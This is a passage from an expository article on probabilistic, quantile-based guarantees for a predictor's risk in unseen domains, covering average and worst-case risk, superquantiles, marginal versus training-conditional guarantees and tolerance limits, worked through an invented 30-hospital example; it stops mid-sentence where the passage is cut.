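# Probabilistic guarantees on a predictor's risk in unseen domains

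## Domains, risk and predictions for a domain never seen

People usually train a machine-learning system on data from a few institutions or sites and then use it somewhere else. For example, they might train a classifier on records from some hospitals and use it in a hospital that supplied none. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. Some of its results bound a system's average error over all the places where people might use it, and others bound the error in the worst of those places. Intermediate results guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the error stays below a stated level in most new places.

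A predictor f is a fixed rule that turns an input x, such as an X-ray or a photograph, into a guess at a label y, such as a diagnosis or a species. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each guess. The simplest is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A domain (some papers write "environment") is one source of data, such as a hospital or a camera site, and the theory treats it as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The risk of f in that domain is its expected loss there:

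R(f, D) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. A predictor has a separate risk in each domain, and nobody observes these risks exactly. For example, a hospital that tries the predictor on 500 patients gets only an estimate of the risk at that hospital.

Camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, show how much these risks can differ. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) randomly chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to recognize 15 kinds of animal using pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the old locations and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so differences in background and lighting are more likely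 causes.

All those cameras were in one region. *WildIng* (2026) studies a larger shift, between the African savanna and the semi-arid south-western United States. Whoever frames the problem therefore partly decides what counts as a domain. A domain could even be one camera in a given season. Beery and colleagues found that splitting their pictures at a single date made the test harder, because vegetation and animals change over the year.

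Hospitals also differ in less visible ways. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) list how staff collect specimens, which batch of chemicals they use, and patients' diets, surroundings and genes. Any of these can change how test results relate to diagnoses. A predictor trained at Harvard may then do worse on Stanford's patients than Stanford's own predictor does, and vice versa. This difficulty is nicknamed the "Harvard-Stanford problem".

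### Two layers of sampling

To reason about hospitals that nobody has visited, theorists assume that domains are themselves drawn from a probability distribution Q, called the meta-distribution. The data consist of m domains drawn from Q and n examples drawn from each domain. The new domain is one more draw from Q.

In the standard version, both layers are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. The pooled examples are not i.i.d., however, because two patients at one hospital usually have more in common than two patients at different hospitals. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that ordinary machine-learning theory is the special case in which Q yields only one domain.

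Blanchard, Lee and Scott founded the study of domain generalisation on this model in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). The idea of a distribution over learning tasks is older. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Baxter's work on "learning to learn", published in 2000. The 2011 paper's application was sorting blood cells. Each of 35 patients was a domain, with a sample of between 10,000 and 100,000 cells. Many real collections also have plenty of examples but few domains.

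Having a lot of data from each domain does not make up for having few domains. In an invented example that later sections also use, thirty hospitals test a finished diagnostic classifier, each on 500 of its own patients, none of whom played any part in its training. Each hospital is a domain, so m = 30 and n = 500. The average error rate over the hospitals is 0.12, and the highest is 0.24, or 120 wrong diagnoses out of 500.

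The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which patients were sampled, so the hospitals really do differ. At a hospital with a true error rate of 0.12, the rate observed on 500 patients has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so 0.24 is about eight standard deviations away.

Now suppose someone wants to know the average error rate over all hospitals in Q. The observed average misses it by a random amount whose variance is

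σ²/m + v/(mn),

where σ² is the variance of the true risk from one domain to another and v is the typical variance of the loss within a domain. Only the second term contains n. If the true error rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 across hospitals (an assumption, for the arithmetic), the standard error of the average is 0.0095. Ten times as many patients at each hospital, 150,000 in all, would bring it down to 0.0092. The original 15,000 patients spread over 300 hospitals, 50 at each, would bring it down to 0.0039.

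The same pattern holds when the data also serve to choose the predictor. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2011 that, with probability at least 1−δ, the average observed loss lies close to the true average risk for every predictor in a certain class at once. Without its constants, their bound on the gap is

((log m + log 1/δ)/n)^(a/2) + 1/√m + √(log(1/δ)/m),

where a is a smoothness exponent between 0 and 1. As n grows the first term vanishes, and the other two stay where they were.

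The 2021 analysis by Blanchard and colleagues shows that their learning method approaches the best average risk attainable with samples of the given size as the number of domains, m, grows, even if the number of examples per domain stays bounded. In the smoothest case (a = 1), extra examples hardly improve the bound once each domain has about as many examples as there are domains. This is only a rough guide, since it comes from an upper bound for one family of methods. It suggests that 500 patients at each of 30 hospitals is more than enough per hospital, and that the investigators need more hospitals.

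Evidence from real data is more limited. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the pictures from their ten training locations, with the pictures already cropped to the animals. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so the last doubling added only 0.4 percentage points. But accuracy was also flat as the number of training locations rose from two to ten, and they expected the gap between old and new locations to narrow only with many more than ten. Their experiment supports the claim that more examples per domain are not enough to close the gap, but it does not show that adding a few domains would close it.

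### The average case and the worst case

With Q in place, the obvious aim is low risk on average, and this is how Blanchard, Lee and Scott posed the problem:

minimise over f: E[R(f, D)], with D drawn from Q.

(Their predictor may also use unlabelled data from the new domain, which the formula leaves out.) A health ministry that cares about the total number of misdiagnoses might want this average. A single hospital might not, because it uses the classifier on its own patients and gains nothing from low error rates elsewhere. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 0.25 can mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and an error on every prediction in the rest.

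Real risks can also be so skewed that the mean describes neither the typical domain nor the bad ones. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, trained an animal classifier in the ordinary way on images from 243 camera traps and tested it on 48 others, using a loss that can exceed 1. The mean risk over the 48 cameras was 1.31 and the median was 0.76. About a quarter of the cameras had a risk of 2.25 or more, and the worst had 5.25.

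The other classical aim is to do as well as possible in the worst domain:

minimise over f: max R(f, D), over every possible domain D.

The worst-case objective comes from robust optimisation, which plans for the least favourable conditions. In domain generalisation, it is the stated aim of invariant risk minimisation, a method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 and that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes in these terms. The method looks for features of the data for which the same predictor is best in every domain. The formula no longer includes Q, so a rare domain counts as much as a common one.

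Nobody can compute this maximum because most of the domains are unseen. Without limits on what a domain may be, the maximum is also uninformative. Albuquerque and colleagues note that for any fixed predictor one can define a distribution on which its risk is high. With 0–1 loss, an example is a domain where every label differs from the predictor's answer. Every predictor then has a worst-case error rate of 1, so the maximum cannot be used to rank them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) likewise acknowledges that, without assumptions, no one can verify or attain invariance across all environments, since no one has access to them all.

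Limiting the set of domains makes the problem solvable, but a broad set still produces overly cautious predictors. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns of "overly pessimistic models" optimized for implausible distributions. For example, if one classifier has an error rate of 0.12 at 999 hospitals and 0.40 at the thousandth, and another has an error rate of 0.35 at all of them, the worst-case rule selects the second.

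The same paper takes the maximum risk over groups already present in the training data. This also protects against any new mixture of those groups, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts and cannot exceed the largest of them. It does not protect a hospital with a kind of patient or equipment that appears in none of the groups.

In the 30-hospital example, even the average and the observed maximum together don't determine how likely a new hospital is to have a high error rate. An average of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.24 could mean that 15 hospitals had no errors and 15 had an error rate of 0.24, or that 29 had a rate of about 0.116 and one had 0.24. If the observed hospitals are typical, a new hospital has roughly an even chance of a 0.24 error rate in the first case and about a one in thirty chance in the second.

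### What ties a new domain to the observed ones

Much depends on that "if". Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu give the simplest argument that it, or something like it, is unavoidable. Suppose all the observed populations are identical and the new one differs markedly from them. Then there is little reason to think that lessons from the observed populations will hold in the new one. More data of the same kind would not help. The 30 hospitals would produce the same records whether or not the 31st resembled them, so no calculation on those records can distinguish the two cases, and the link between the 30 hospitals and the 31st has to come from outside the data.

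Many researchers link the observed domains to the new one by restricting how domains may differ. The covariate shift assumption, for example, allows the frequencies of inputs to change but keeps the relation between input and label fixed. Eastwood and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when the causes of the differences are unknown. In a 2026 paper, Dwork and colleagues assume no link between domains, but their guarantee is weaker. Their learner does about as well in the new domain as the worst candidate that performed acceptably in every observed one. If the observed domains were uninformative, that candidate may be very bad, which would make the guarantee useless.

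The guarantees about proportions link the new domain to the observed ones differently, through sampling. They assume that the new domain is drawn from Q, as the observed ones were, but assume nothing about how domains differ. This assumption makes the 30 identical hospitals informative. If a tenth of all hospitals were of another type, 30 independent draws would miss that type with a probability of only about 4% (0.9^30).

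Eastwood and colleagues describe how an investigator could justify the assumption that domains are i.i.d. by selecting 100 US hospitals at random, collecting and labeling their data, training the system, and deploying it to all US hospitals. They admit that domains are rarely i.i.d. in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers, and that the scheme would not cover new hospitals.

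Some arguments need only exchangeable domains, meaning that the domains' joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. I.i.d. domains are always exchangeable, but exchangeable domains need not be independent. Suppose an official draws 31 hospitals by lot from a national register, without replacement. The draws are not independent, because each one changes what remains for the next, but they are exchangeable, because every order of the same 31 hospitals is equally likely. Hospitals that join a study in order of enthusiasm, the best equipped first, are not exchangeable, because their order depends on their characteristics.

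Suppose the 31st hospital did come out of such a lottery together with the other 30, and is now deciding whether to use the classifier. If it also tests the classifier on 500 patients, exchangeability implies that, before any of the results are known, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest measured error rate of the 31. Exchangeability does not imply that its error rate will be 0.12, which is an average over hospitals that visibly differ, or that its rate will be at most 0.24, which is only the highest rate among the first 30 hospitals.

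## What the guarantee says and how it differs from bounds on average or worst-case risk

Before it adopts the classifier, the 31st hospital would like a ceiling on its own error rate. The data from the other 30 hospitals cannot supply one for that particular hospital, but they can support a statement about hospitals in general, such as "with 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 0.2 in at least 90% of hospitals". The general form is

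Pr_S{ Pr_D[R(f, D) ≤ t] ≥ α } ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is a new domain drawn from Q, and S stands for all the observed domains and their data. The predictor f and the threshold t may both depend on S, since investigators might train the predictor on S or compute the threshold from it.

Eastwood and colleagues define the inner condition, under which a predictor "generalizes with risk t at level α". Dwork and colleagues (2025) write out both probabilities. They track the fraction of domains in which the error rate exceeds the threshold. In the notation used here, that fraction must be at most 1−α.

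The threshold t is the error rate allowed among patients within one hospital, so at t = 0.2, up to one diagnosis in five may be wrong there. The level α is the minimum fraction of hospitals that must stay within that threshold. At α = 0.9, up to one hospital in ten may exceed it, by any amount. The confidence 1−δ applies to the investigation itself. If many teams each drew their own 30 hospitals and followed the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of them would reach a false statement, and a team cannot tell from its own data whether it is one of them. With the same data, a higher α or a smaller δ generally requires a higher t.

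The risk in the statement is the true error rate, not the measured one. A hospital with a true rate of exactly 0.2 would measure more than 0.2 on roughly half of all samples of 500 patients. Even a hospital with a true rate of 0.35 is consistent with the statement, because up to a tenth of hospitals may exceed the threshold. If the statement is true, a random patient at a random hospital gets the right diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so α = 0.9 does not mean that nine patients in ten are diagnosed correctly.

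The fraction α also depends on how Q weights the domains. If Q gives every hospital the same weight, a clinic with 1,000 patients counts as much as a hospital with 100,000. If the largest tenth of hospitals treat half of all patients, a guarantee for 90% of hospitals still allows a high error rate for half the patients. Investigators who want α to be a fraction of patients could instead draw hospitals with probability proportional to their number of patients.

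Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, describe the same choice for average risk. They argue that a company that wants satisfied clients should weight its clients equally, while one that wants as few mistakes as possible should give more weight to clients with more data. One of their datasets has 953 tasks with between 102 and 22,530 training examples each, so the two weightings can differ greatly.

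### The quantile of the risk distribution

The classifier's true error rate at a hospital drawn from Q is a random number, and the distribution of that number is the classifier's risk distribution. Hospitals can differ in many ways, but the risk distribution involves only one number per hospital. As Eastwood and colleagues point out, this lets investigators study how error rates vary without describing how hospitals vary.

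Fixing α and looking for the lowest t that satisfies the inner condition gives the α-quantile risk:

q_α(f) = min{ t : Pr_D[R(f, D) ≤ t] ≥ α }.

People in finance call this quantity the value at risk when it is computed for a portfolio's losses. The risk is at most t in at least a fraction α of domains exactly when q_α(f) ≤ t, so proving the guarantee means proving an upper bound on the quantile that holds with confidence 1−δ. Eastwood and colleagues also train predictors by minimizing q_α(f).

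The choice of α can change which predictor looks better. On the 48 new camera traps, Eastwood and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained classifier with one trained by invariant risk minimisation. The ordinary classifier had the lower median risk, 0.76 against 1.24. Its 0.9-quantile risk was higher, at 2.73 against 2.36, but its 0.99-quantile risk was lower again, at 4.99 against 6.95. (With 48 cameras, the 0.99-quantile depends almost entirely on the worst one or two.)

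The table compares the quantile with other summaries of the risk distribution for a few invented predictors. The superquantile is the average risk over the worst 10% of domains, and the essential supremum is the smallest upper bound on risk that holds with probability 1.

| Risk across domains | Average | 0.9-quantile | 0.9-superquantile | Essential supremum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every domain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
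| 0 in half, 0.5 in half | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 in three quarters, 1.0 in a quarter | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 in 95%, 0.25 in 5% | 0.2025 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 in 95%, 1.0 in 5% | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Which of two predictors is better can depend on how their risks are summarized. One predictor might have a risk of 0.3 in every domain, and another a risk of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. The uneven predictor has the lower average risk (0.25 versus 0.3) and the lower median risk (0 versus 0.3). At α = 0.9 the even predictor is better, because its 0.9-quantile of risk is 0.3 rather than 0.5. The ranking also depends on the threshold t. If the domains are hospitals that can tolerate an error rate of 0.3, the even predictor is acceptable in all of them and the uneven one in half. If they can tolerate only 0.25, the even predictor is acceptable in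 none of them, and the uneven one is still acceptable in half. The choice of t or α therefore has to be based on the application.

### High-probability bounds on average risk

Many theorems about learning from several domains contain the words "with probability at least 1−δ" and yet bound only an average. Their form is

Pr_S{ E_D[R(f, D)] ≤ b } ≥ 1 − δ.

In a bound on average risk, the high probability is only over the draw of the observed domains and their data. The bound takes an expectation over new domains, so low risk on some can offset high risk on others. The 2011 bound of Blanchard, Lee and Scott has this form.

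The usual bounds in meta-learning, the study of systems that use data from many tasks to become better at learning new ones, also apply to average risk. In meta-learning, a new task normally comes with some training data, and its risk is the expected loss after the system has learned from those data. Zakerinia and Lampert prove such bounds by first using the observed losses to bound the true risks in the observed tasks, then using those risks to bound the average over all tasks. When the risks are small, their margin of error shrinks at a rate of 1/m + 1/n, instead of the slower 1/√m + 1/√n of earlier bounds. But even with unlimited data, b could not fall below the average itself, which may not reveal total failure in a quarter of the domains.

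The term "single-draw bound" in *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) refers to one random choice of a learner's settings, though it sounds like a bound for one new domain. The paper considers learners that choose their settings partly at random, and distinguishes three kinds of bound on the gap between the loss on the observed tasks and the expected loss on new ones. An average bound averages the gap over both the training data and the learner's random choice. A PAC-Bayesian bound holds with high probability over the training data, but still averages over the learner's choice. A single-draw bound holds with high probability over both the training data and one random choice of settings. In all three, the loss on new tasks is an average over those tasks, so even a single-draw bound does not limit the fraction of tasks with a high loss.

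Some work on meta-learning focuses on the tasks where a predictor performs badly. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) includes a theorem for a new task, but it assumes that the new task's distribution is a weighted combination of the observed tasks' distributions. Guarantees about proportions don't need this assumption.

The distinction between averages and proportions applies to individual users as well as whole domains. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the example of a wireless base station serving a group of users. Their average delay can be below 30 milliseconds even if two of them wait longer. If the 0.9-quantile of the delay is at most 30 milliseconds, at least 90% of users wait no longer than that.

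Markov's inequality turns any bound on an average into some bound on a proportion. Error rates cannot be negative, so if a fraction p of hospitals have error rates of t or more, those hospitals alone contribute at least p × t to the average. It follows that

Pr_D[R(f, D) ≥ t] ≤ E_D[R(f, D)] / t.

If the average error rate over all hospitals in Q is 0.12, at most half of them can have an error rate of 0.24 or more. This bound is the best possible without further information, because half the hospitals could have a rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 0.24. For α = 0.9, Markov's inequality gives a threshold of 0.12/0.1 = 1.2, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Obtaining t = 0.2 at α = 0.9 this way would require an average of at most 0.02.

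Knowing how much the error rates vary across hospitals helps. If their standard deviation is 0.05, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of hospitals with a rate of 0.24 or more to about 15%. But investigators would have to estimate that standard deviation from 30 hospitals.

Converting from a proportion to an average loses less. With 0–1 loss, a risk of at most t in a fraction α of domains implies an average of at most αt + (1−α), because the risk in the remaining domains is at most 1. For t = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the average is at most 0.28.

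### The worst case and the essential supremum

At α = 1 the quantile becomes the essential supremum, the smallest t for which the risk is at most t with probability 1. Unlike the maximum over all possible domains, it does not depend on domains to which Q gives probability zero, but Eastwood and colleagues show that the two usually coincide.

If the domains form a list and each has a positive probability, the lowest ceiling on the risk that holds with probability 1 equals the maximum risk, because it must cover every domain. The two are also equal in many cases where the domains vary continuously. Suppose each domain consists of images rotated by a certain angle, Q gives positive probability to every range of angles, and the risk changes smoothly with the angle. If the risk is close to its maximum at one angle, it is also close to its maximum at all nearby angles, which together have a positive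 probability. A ceiling that holds with probability 1 therefore cannot be lower than the maximum. Introducing Q does not make the worst-case aim less cautious unless the level is set below 1.

A sample of domains also cannot give a useful bound on the essential supremum of the risk without further assumptions. If the classifier is always wrong at a type of hospital that makes up 1% of the total, 30 independent draws would miss that type with probability about 0.74 (0.99^30). With 300 draws the probability falls to about 0.05, but the sample would probably still miss a type that makes up 0.1% of hospitals.

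The definition of learnability in the 2025 paper by Dwork and colleagues uses the worst case as a benchmark for what is possible, but its guarantee on the learned predictor covers a proportion of domains. It assumes that some predictor in the class has a risk below t, by a fixed margin, in essentially every domain. The learner must then find a predictor with a risk of at most t in a fraction α of domains.

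### The superquantile

The last two predictors in the table have the same 0.9-quantile risk of 0.2, although one of them fails completely in 5% of domains. The quantile marks where the worst 10% of domains begin, and what happens beyond that point does not affect it. The superquantile averages over those domains:

SQ_α(f) = (1/(1−α)) ∫ q_u(f) du, with u running from α to 1.

*Superquantiles at Work* (2022) defines the superquantile as the mean of the quantiles above the level. It is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. For each of the two predictors, the worst 10% of domains consist of the 5% with the higher risk and 5% with a risk of 0.2. The superquantiles are therefore (0.25 + 0.2)/2 = 0.225 and (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

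A common shortcut is to average the risk over all domains where it is at least q_α. Eastwood and colleagues use this version and note that it assumes a continuous risk distribution. It goes wrong here. Every domain has a risk of at least 0.2, so the shortcut averages over all of them and returns 0.2025 and 0.24. A formula that works in general is

SQ_α(f) = min over s of { s + E_D[max(R(f, D) − s, 0)] / (1−α) }.

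For the predictor that fails completely in 5% of domains, the minimum is at s = 0.2. The average excess over 0.2 is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Dividing this by 0.1 gives 0.4, and adding s = 0.2 gives 0.6.

The superquantile is never smaller than the quantile. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) describes it as the quantile plus a non-negative term. So if the 0.9-superquantile is at most 0.225, the risk is at most 0.225 in at least 90% of domains. The reverse does not hold, since the predictor with a quantile of 0.2 has a superquantile of 0.6.

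The superquantile is also convex, which makes it easier to minimise and ensures that a mixture of two predictors never scores worse than both of them. The quantile lacks this property. Suppose two predictors each have a risk of 1 in 8% of domains and 0 elsewhere, and that they fail in different domains. Both have a 0.9-quantile risk of 0. If a hospital tosses a coin for each patient to decide which predictor to use, the combination has a risk of 0.5 in 16% of domains, so its 0.9-quantile risk is 0.5. The superquantile falls from 0.8 for each predictor to 0.5 for the mixture, because the mixture doesn't fail completely in any domain.

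*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) applies the superquantile to federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The aim is to reduce the model's loss on clients whose data are far from the average.

Eastwood and colleagues also connect the superquantile to robust optimisation. At α = 0.9, it equals the highest average risk that changing Q can produce without multiplying any domain's probability by more than 1/(1−α) = 10. At α = 0, Q cannot change, so the superquantile is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, the superquantile approaches the essential supremum. A bound on it therefore gives some protection if the mix of hospitals shifts, but none against hospitals that have zero probability under Q.

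The superquantile is harder to certify than the quantile because it depends on how bad the worst domains are, and a sample may contain few or none of them. If the loss has no known upper limit, a very rare domain could raise the superquantile by any amount. The problem is smaller with 0–1 loss, which cannot exceed 1. A bound on the quantile doesn't require an upper limit on the loss.

### Marginal and training-conditional guarantees

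A statement that "a new domain has a risk of at most t with probability 90%" is ambiguous, even when it is clearly about proportions. It may be a marginal guarantee, with a single probability over the observed data and the new domain together:

Pr_{S,D}[R(f, D) ≤ t] ≥ α.

Or it may be a training-conditional guarantee, which has the two nested probabilities of the original definition.

Before anyone sees the results, the probability that the 31st hospital's measured error rate is no higher than the highest of the other 30 is at least 30/31, or about 0.97. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all the sets of 30 hospitals the lottery might have produced. Once the highest of the 30 rates is known to be 0.24, the fraction of other hospitals at or below 0.24 could be higher or lower than 0.97. If the draws were independent, about 4% of such studies would include no hospital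 from the worst tenth, so at least a tenth of hospitals would exceed the maximum those studies report.

Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe an extreme case for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value of a label. A method could meet a 90% marginal guarantee with intervals that always contain the true value for 90% of training sets and never contain it for the other 10%. In the domain setting, nine studies in ten would produce a threshold that every new hospital meets, and the tenth would produce one that no new hospital meets. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) also treats such an outcome as highly undesirable in practice, although it is consistent with the marginal guarantee.

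Bian and Barber proved that two established methods, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, can come close to this extreme case when the sample is large and the learning algorithm is constructed for the purpose. Both methods reuse the same data to fit the predictor and to set the width of the intervals. Methods that set the width on held-out data do not have this problem, as Vovk showed in a 2012 paper. Bian and Barber trace the training-conditional form to the "tolerance limits" of Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943.

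Training-conditional and marginal guarantees each imply a weaker version of the other. A training-conditional guarantee with level α and confidence 1−δ implies a marginal guarantee of at least α(1−δ), which is 0.855 for α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The converse follows from applying Markov's inequality to the fraction of domains in which the threshold fails. A marginal guarantee of 99% limits that fraction to an average of 1% across studies, so it can reach 10% in at most a tenth of them. The implied training-conditional guarantee therefore covers only 90% of domains with 90% confidence.

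The marginal form requires weaker assumptions, since exchangeable domains are enough for arguments like the lottery. The training-conditional form usually requires independent draws from Q, but it is closer to what the 31st hospital needs, because that hospital will use a threshold from a single completed study.

### Whether to accept failure in improbable domains

Eastwood and colleagues argue for a probabilistic aim, saying that worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice and that planning for them makes predictors overcautious. They point to similar changes in older fields. Engineers in control theory replaced some requirements that had to hold for every possible disturbance with ones that had to hold for most. In computer science, Spielman and Teng used a probabilistic analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimisation problems, is usually fast even though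 it is extremely slow on some problems.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) makes a similar argument about changes to individual inputs, such as small alterations to an image. Training against the worst possible alteration can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so the paper proposes robustness to most alterations instead. Its experiments on three datasets of small images support the idea that this balances accuracy and robustness better. The setting is different, however, because failure in a single domain, such as a hospital, can put every patient there at risk rather than spoil one prediction.

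The main objection rests on that difference. In a country with 1,000 hospitals, a guarantee at α = 0.9 is compatible with total failure in 100 of them, and it doesn't identify which 100. The failures may be concentrated in hospitals with unusual patients or old equipment, so that the same people bear the errors every year.

Optimising the quantile can make this worse. The predictor with a risk of 0.2 in 95% of domains and 0.25 in the rest has a higher 0.9-quantile risk than one with a risk of 0.19 in 95% and 1.0 in the rest. Minimising the 0.9-quantile risk would therefore select the second predictor, which lowers the risk by 0.01 in most hospitals but fails completely in one out of twenty. The quantile criterion is intended to be more cautious than the average, yet minimising the average would select the first predictor, whose average risk is 0.2025 compared with 0.2305 for the second.

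One response is to raise α. At α = 0.99 the second predictor's quantile is 1.0, which reveals the problem. But raising α only reduces the fraction of domains where a predictor can fail badly, and the guarantee then takes more domains to certify. Another response is to bound the superquantile, which accounts for the size of the failures as well as their frequency and would clearly separate these two predictors at α = 0.9. Eastwood and colleagues recommend examining the whole risk distribution, and they suggest that in medicine people could specify the quantile that matters to them.

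A method can also aim for the best worst case over plausible domains only. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study decisions such as how much of a new coffee product to stock when there are no sales data for it. They assume that the new product's demand distribution comes from the same meta-distribution as those of existing products. They use the existing products to estimate a set of plausible distributions, with a parameter that controls how cautious the set is, and choose the decision with the best worst case over that set. If such a set contains a new domain with probability α, the highest risk within it is a threshold that holds at level α. The domains outside the set are still neglected.

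The strongest reason to accept a probabilistic guarantee, even though it leaves out a fraction of domains, is that no criterion can rule out rare failures from only a sample of domains. The level α at least specifies how large that fraction is. Whether the fraction is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can detect it in time.

Total failure is often the easiest kind to detect. If the classifier were always wrong at a hospital, the hospital would find out by testing it on a handful of patients with known diagnoses. Telling an error rate of 0.25 from one of 0.2 takes several hundred patients. A local test before use would therefore catch many of the cases that the quantile leaves out. It would not help where the true diagnosis emerges only years later, or where even the first few errors are unacceptable.

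## Certifying a fixed predictor from its record on sampled domains

The classifier was finished before the 30 hospitals tested it, so if the hospitals are independent draws from Q, its error rates there are independent draws from its risk distribution. Certifying the classifier means using these m = 30 error rates to compute an upper bound on a high quantile of that distribution.

Statisticians solved this problem in the 1940s for factory quality control. An upper tolerance limit is a number computed from a sample such that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated fraction of the population lies at or below it. Such a limit is the same as an upper confidence bound on a quantile, as Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) explain in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*. A threshold t that satisfies the guarantee is therefore an upper tolerance limit for the risk distribution.

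We first assume that each hospital's true error rate is known, so 0.24 is the true rate at the worst of the 30. We can correct afterwards for having only 500 patients per hospital.

### The largest of m risks

The simplest threshold is the largest observed risk. It covers less than a fraction α of domains only if it lies below the α-quantile q_α(f), and this happens only if all m risks lie below q_α(f). By the definition of a quantile, the risk in one random domain is below q_α(f) with probability at most α. The domains are independent, so all m risks are below it with probability at most α^m. Therefore

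Pr_S{ Pr_D[R(f, D) ≤ max R_i] ≥ α } ≥ 1 − α^m,

where R_i is the risk in the i-th observed domain. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the risk distribution. If that distribution is continuous, the confidence is exactly 1−α^m, and ties between domains can only raise it.

Confidence of 1−δ requires α^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log α. At 95% confidence, covering 90% of domains requires 29 sampled domains, covering 95% requires 59, and covering 99% requires 299. These numbers are well known in nuclear engineering. According to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, the German nuclear safety institute introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s, under the name of the statistician Samuel Wilks. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) checks the figure of 59 by simulation.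 In about 940 of 1,000 samples of 59 values each, the maximum covered at least 95% of the distribution. The expected count was 952, with a standard deviation of about 7.

For the 30 hospitals, solving α^30 = 0.05 gives α = 0.905. With 95% confidence, at least 90.5% of hospitals have an error rate of at most 0.24. At that confidence, the proportion depends only on the number of hospitals sampled. If the worst of the 30 had an error rate of 0.6, the proportion would still be 90.5%, but the threshold would be 0.6.

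### Why the maximum has two different figures attached to it

By the lottery argument, the 31st hospital has a chance of at most 1/31, or 3.2%, of exceeding the highest of the other 30 rates. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that the chance is an average over studies. The tolerance limit gives a training-conditional guarantee that in 95% of studies, at most 9.5% of hospitals exceed the highest of the 30 sampled rates.

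Let U be the fraction of hospitals whose error rate is above the maximum that a study reports. For a continuous risk distribution,

Pr_S(U > u) = (1 − u)^30.

The average of U is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1, which is 1/31, or about 3.2%. In half of all studies, fewer than 2.3% of hospitals would exceed the reported maximum, but in one study out of 20, more than 9.5% would.

Proschan compared both kinds of interval in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) gives the general formula for both figures. The fraction of the population at or below the largest of m values has a Beta(m, 1) distribution. For m = 30, its mean is 30/31 and its 5th percentile is 0.905.

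The relevant figure depends on whether the decision-maker relies on many studies or one. An insurer that covers one new hospital in each of many separate studies could base its premiums on the 3.2%, because good and bad studies would average out. A health ministry that relies on one study to approve the classifier for a whole country should plan for 9.5%, because it has no other studies to average over.

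### Allowing some domains to fail

A threshold set by the maximum is at the mercy of a single bad hospital. Investigators can instead fix a threshold t in advance and count how many domains exceed it. If a fraction p of all domains exceed t, the number of failures among m observed domains has a binomial distribution with parameters m and p. After k failures, the exact upper bound on p, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the solution of

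Σ C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m−j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures. For any p above the solution, a count that low would have probability below δ. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1−p)^m = δ, which again gives the bound for the maximum.

Suppose the investigators fixed t = 0.2 before the tests, and two of the 30 hospitals exceeded it. The observed failure fraction is 6.7%, but the upper bound is 19.5%. (At p = 0.195, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are about 0.0015, 0.011 and 0.038, which add to 0.05.) The investigators can therefore certify an error rate of at most 0.2 in at least 80.5% of hospitals, but not in 90%, even though 93% of the hospitals they tested met it.

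Starting from the ranks gives the same number. The third-highest of 30 risks covers at least 80.5% of domains with 95% confidence, because it fails to do so only when at most two of the 30 risks reach the corresponding quantile. To plan a study, investigators can use an approximation that Scheffé and Tukey published in 1944 and that McVittie and colleagues restate. In the present notation, the number of domains needed when k failures are allowed is

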